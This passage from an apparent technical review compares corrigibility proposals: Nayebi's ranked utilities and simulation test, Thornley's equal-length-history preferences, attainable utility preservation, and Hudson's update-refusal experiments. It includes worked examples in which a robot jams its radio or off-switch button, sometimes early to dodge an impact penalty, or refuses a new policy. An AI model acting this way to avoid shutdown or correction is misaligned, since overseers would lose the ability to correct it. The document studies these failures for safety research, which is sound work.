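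An attacker might also replace the agent's utilities. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could, for example, run a computer program and misbehave only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always predict misbehaviour could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. This result does not rule out proofs about particular agents.

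Checking a limited number of steps is easier, and Nayebi proposes to do it by simulating the agent many times. As he describes the test, however, an agent passes if the estimated rate of violations is below 25%. An agent that commits violations in 10% of runs would therefore probably pass, although his definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

### Histories of equal length

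Thornley has proposed an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, it compares only histories of the same length, so it never prefers a longer history to a shorter one. Suppose such a robot would earn 10 if its supervisor switched it off after ten steps and 50 if she switched it off after fifty. Jamming the radio takes one step, which lowers these amounts to 9 and 49. Jamming also makes the longer history more likely, but the robot does not count that as a gain, so it does not jam the radio.

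Hudson objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, because it ignores how unlikely long histories are when it compares them with each other. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of still running tomorrow might therefore spend its last step preparing for tomorrow. Hudson adds that the approach can also reduce performance. This account comes from a rival, but the objection follows from comparing histories of each length separately. The proposal also seems to address only shutdown, since a robot that receives a new policy runs for just as long as before and may still prefer its old one.

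### Penalties for large effects

Nayebi bases his low-impact utility on attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues tested in the Options and Damage environments. This method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty was not meant to secure shutdown, but it can sometimes have that effect. Suppose the supervisor is about to switch off the robot in room A, and this is the robot's last chance to jam the button. Its ability to pursue other goals falls to 0 if it does nothing but stays near 1 if it jams the button. With a penalty weight of 100, jamming incurs a penalty of 100 and saves a reward of 99, so the robot accepts the shutdown.

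If the robot could also jam the button one step later, doing nothing now would leave its abilities almost unchanged, at about 0.99. Jamming it now would bring a penalty of only about 1 and still save nearly 99, so the robot would jam the button early, before the penalty becomes large.

Designers could include a working off switch among the goals that the agent must leave attainable. But in Nayebi's version the penalty is an average, so if the switch is one of 20 goals, breaking it may add only 0.05 to the penalty. To deter the agent, the weight on low impact would then have to be more than 40 times the weight on the task, which helps explain why he also gives the switch its own utility.

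### Failure probabilities for a regret bound

The designs address different conditions of perfect corrigibility:

| Design | Condition it addresses | Main premise | Effect of small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, including Holtman's correction function | The agent does not pay to block or provoke a correction | Exact compensation, and interference that costs something | None until the error outweighs the cost of interference, then the agent interferes |
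| *Corrigibility Transformation* | The agent accepts any new goal sent through the designated channel | Free refusal, a short-sighted agent and accurate predictions | The agent may block the channel if the error in its predictions exceeds the cost of blocking |
| Nayebi's ranked utilities | The agent waits for approval, keeps the switch working and does not lie | Utilities that are nearly right in every situation | At most Cε chance of failure in one round, with a much weaker bound over several |
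| Thornley's incomplete preferences | The agent does not pay to avoid shutdown | The agent never compares histories of different lengths | A tiny chance of surviving shutdown can determine what it does |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent keeps other goals attainable, and sometimes allows shutdown | The penalty registers interference with the switch | Depends on the penalty's weight and on timing |

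Only Nayebi's design has a proven failure probability. If that probability is 5%, the success probability q in the regret bound for a single attempt is at least 0.95. At γ = 0.99, with ten steps before correction and five to return, the bound on proportional regret rises from 0.14 at q = 1 to 0.18. The 5% applies to every task utility within the allowed range, so it covers robots with wrong goals, which are the ones that need correcting. But this calculation assumes that an agent that waits for approval in a one-round game would also accept a new policy after ten steps, which the theorem does not show.

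His multi-round theorem is closer to that situation but still doesn't cover it. If γ has to be below 0.1, Turner's limit is above 0.9 even when correction never fails and correction and return take a single step.

Hudson instead measured rates experimentally. The fruit test is suitable here because the update conflicted with what the agent was trying to do. The agent refused the update at most 0.2% of the time. If that rate held elsewhere, q would be about 0.998 and the limit would stay at 0.14. However, the rate comes from small networks in a grid world, and Hudson gives no bound on how much it could change for a more capable agent.
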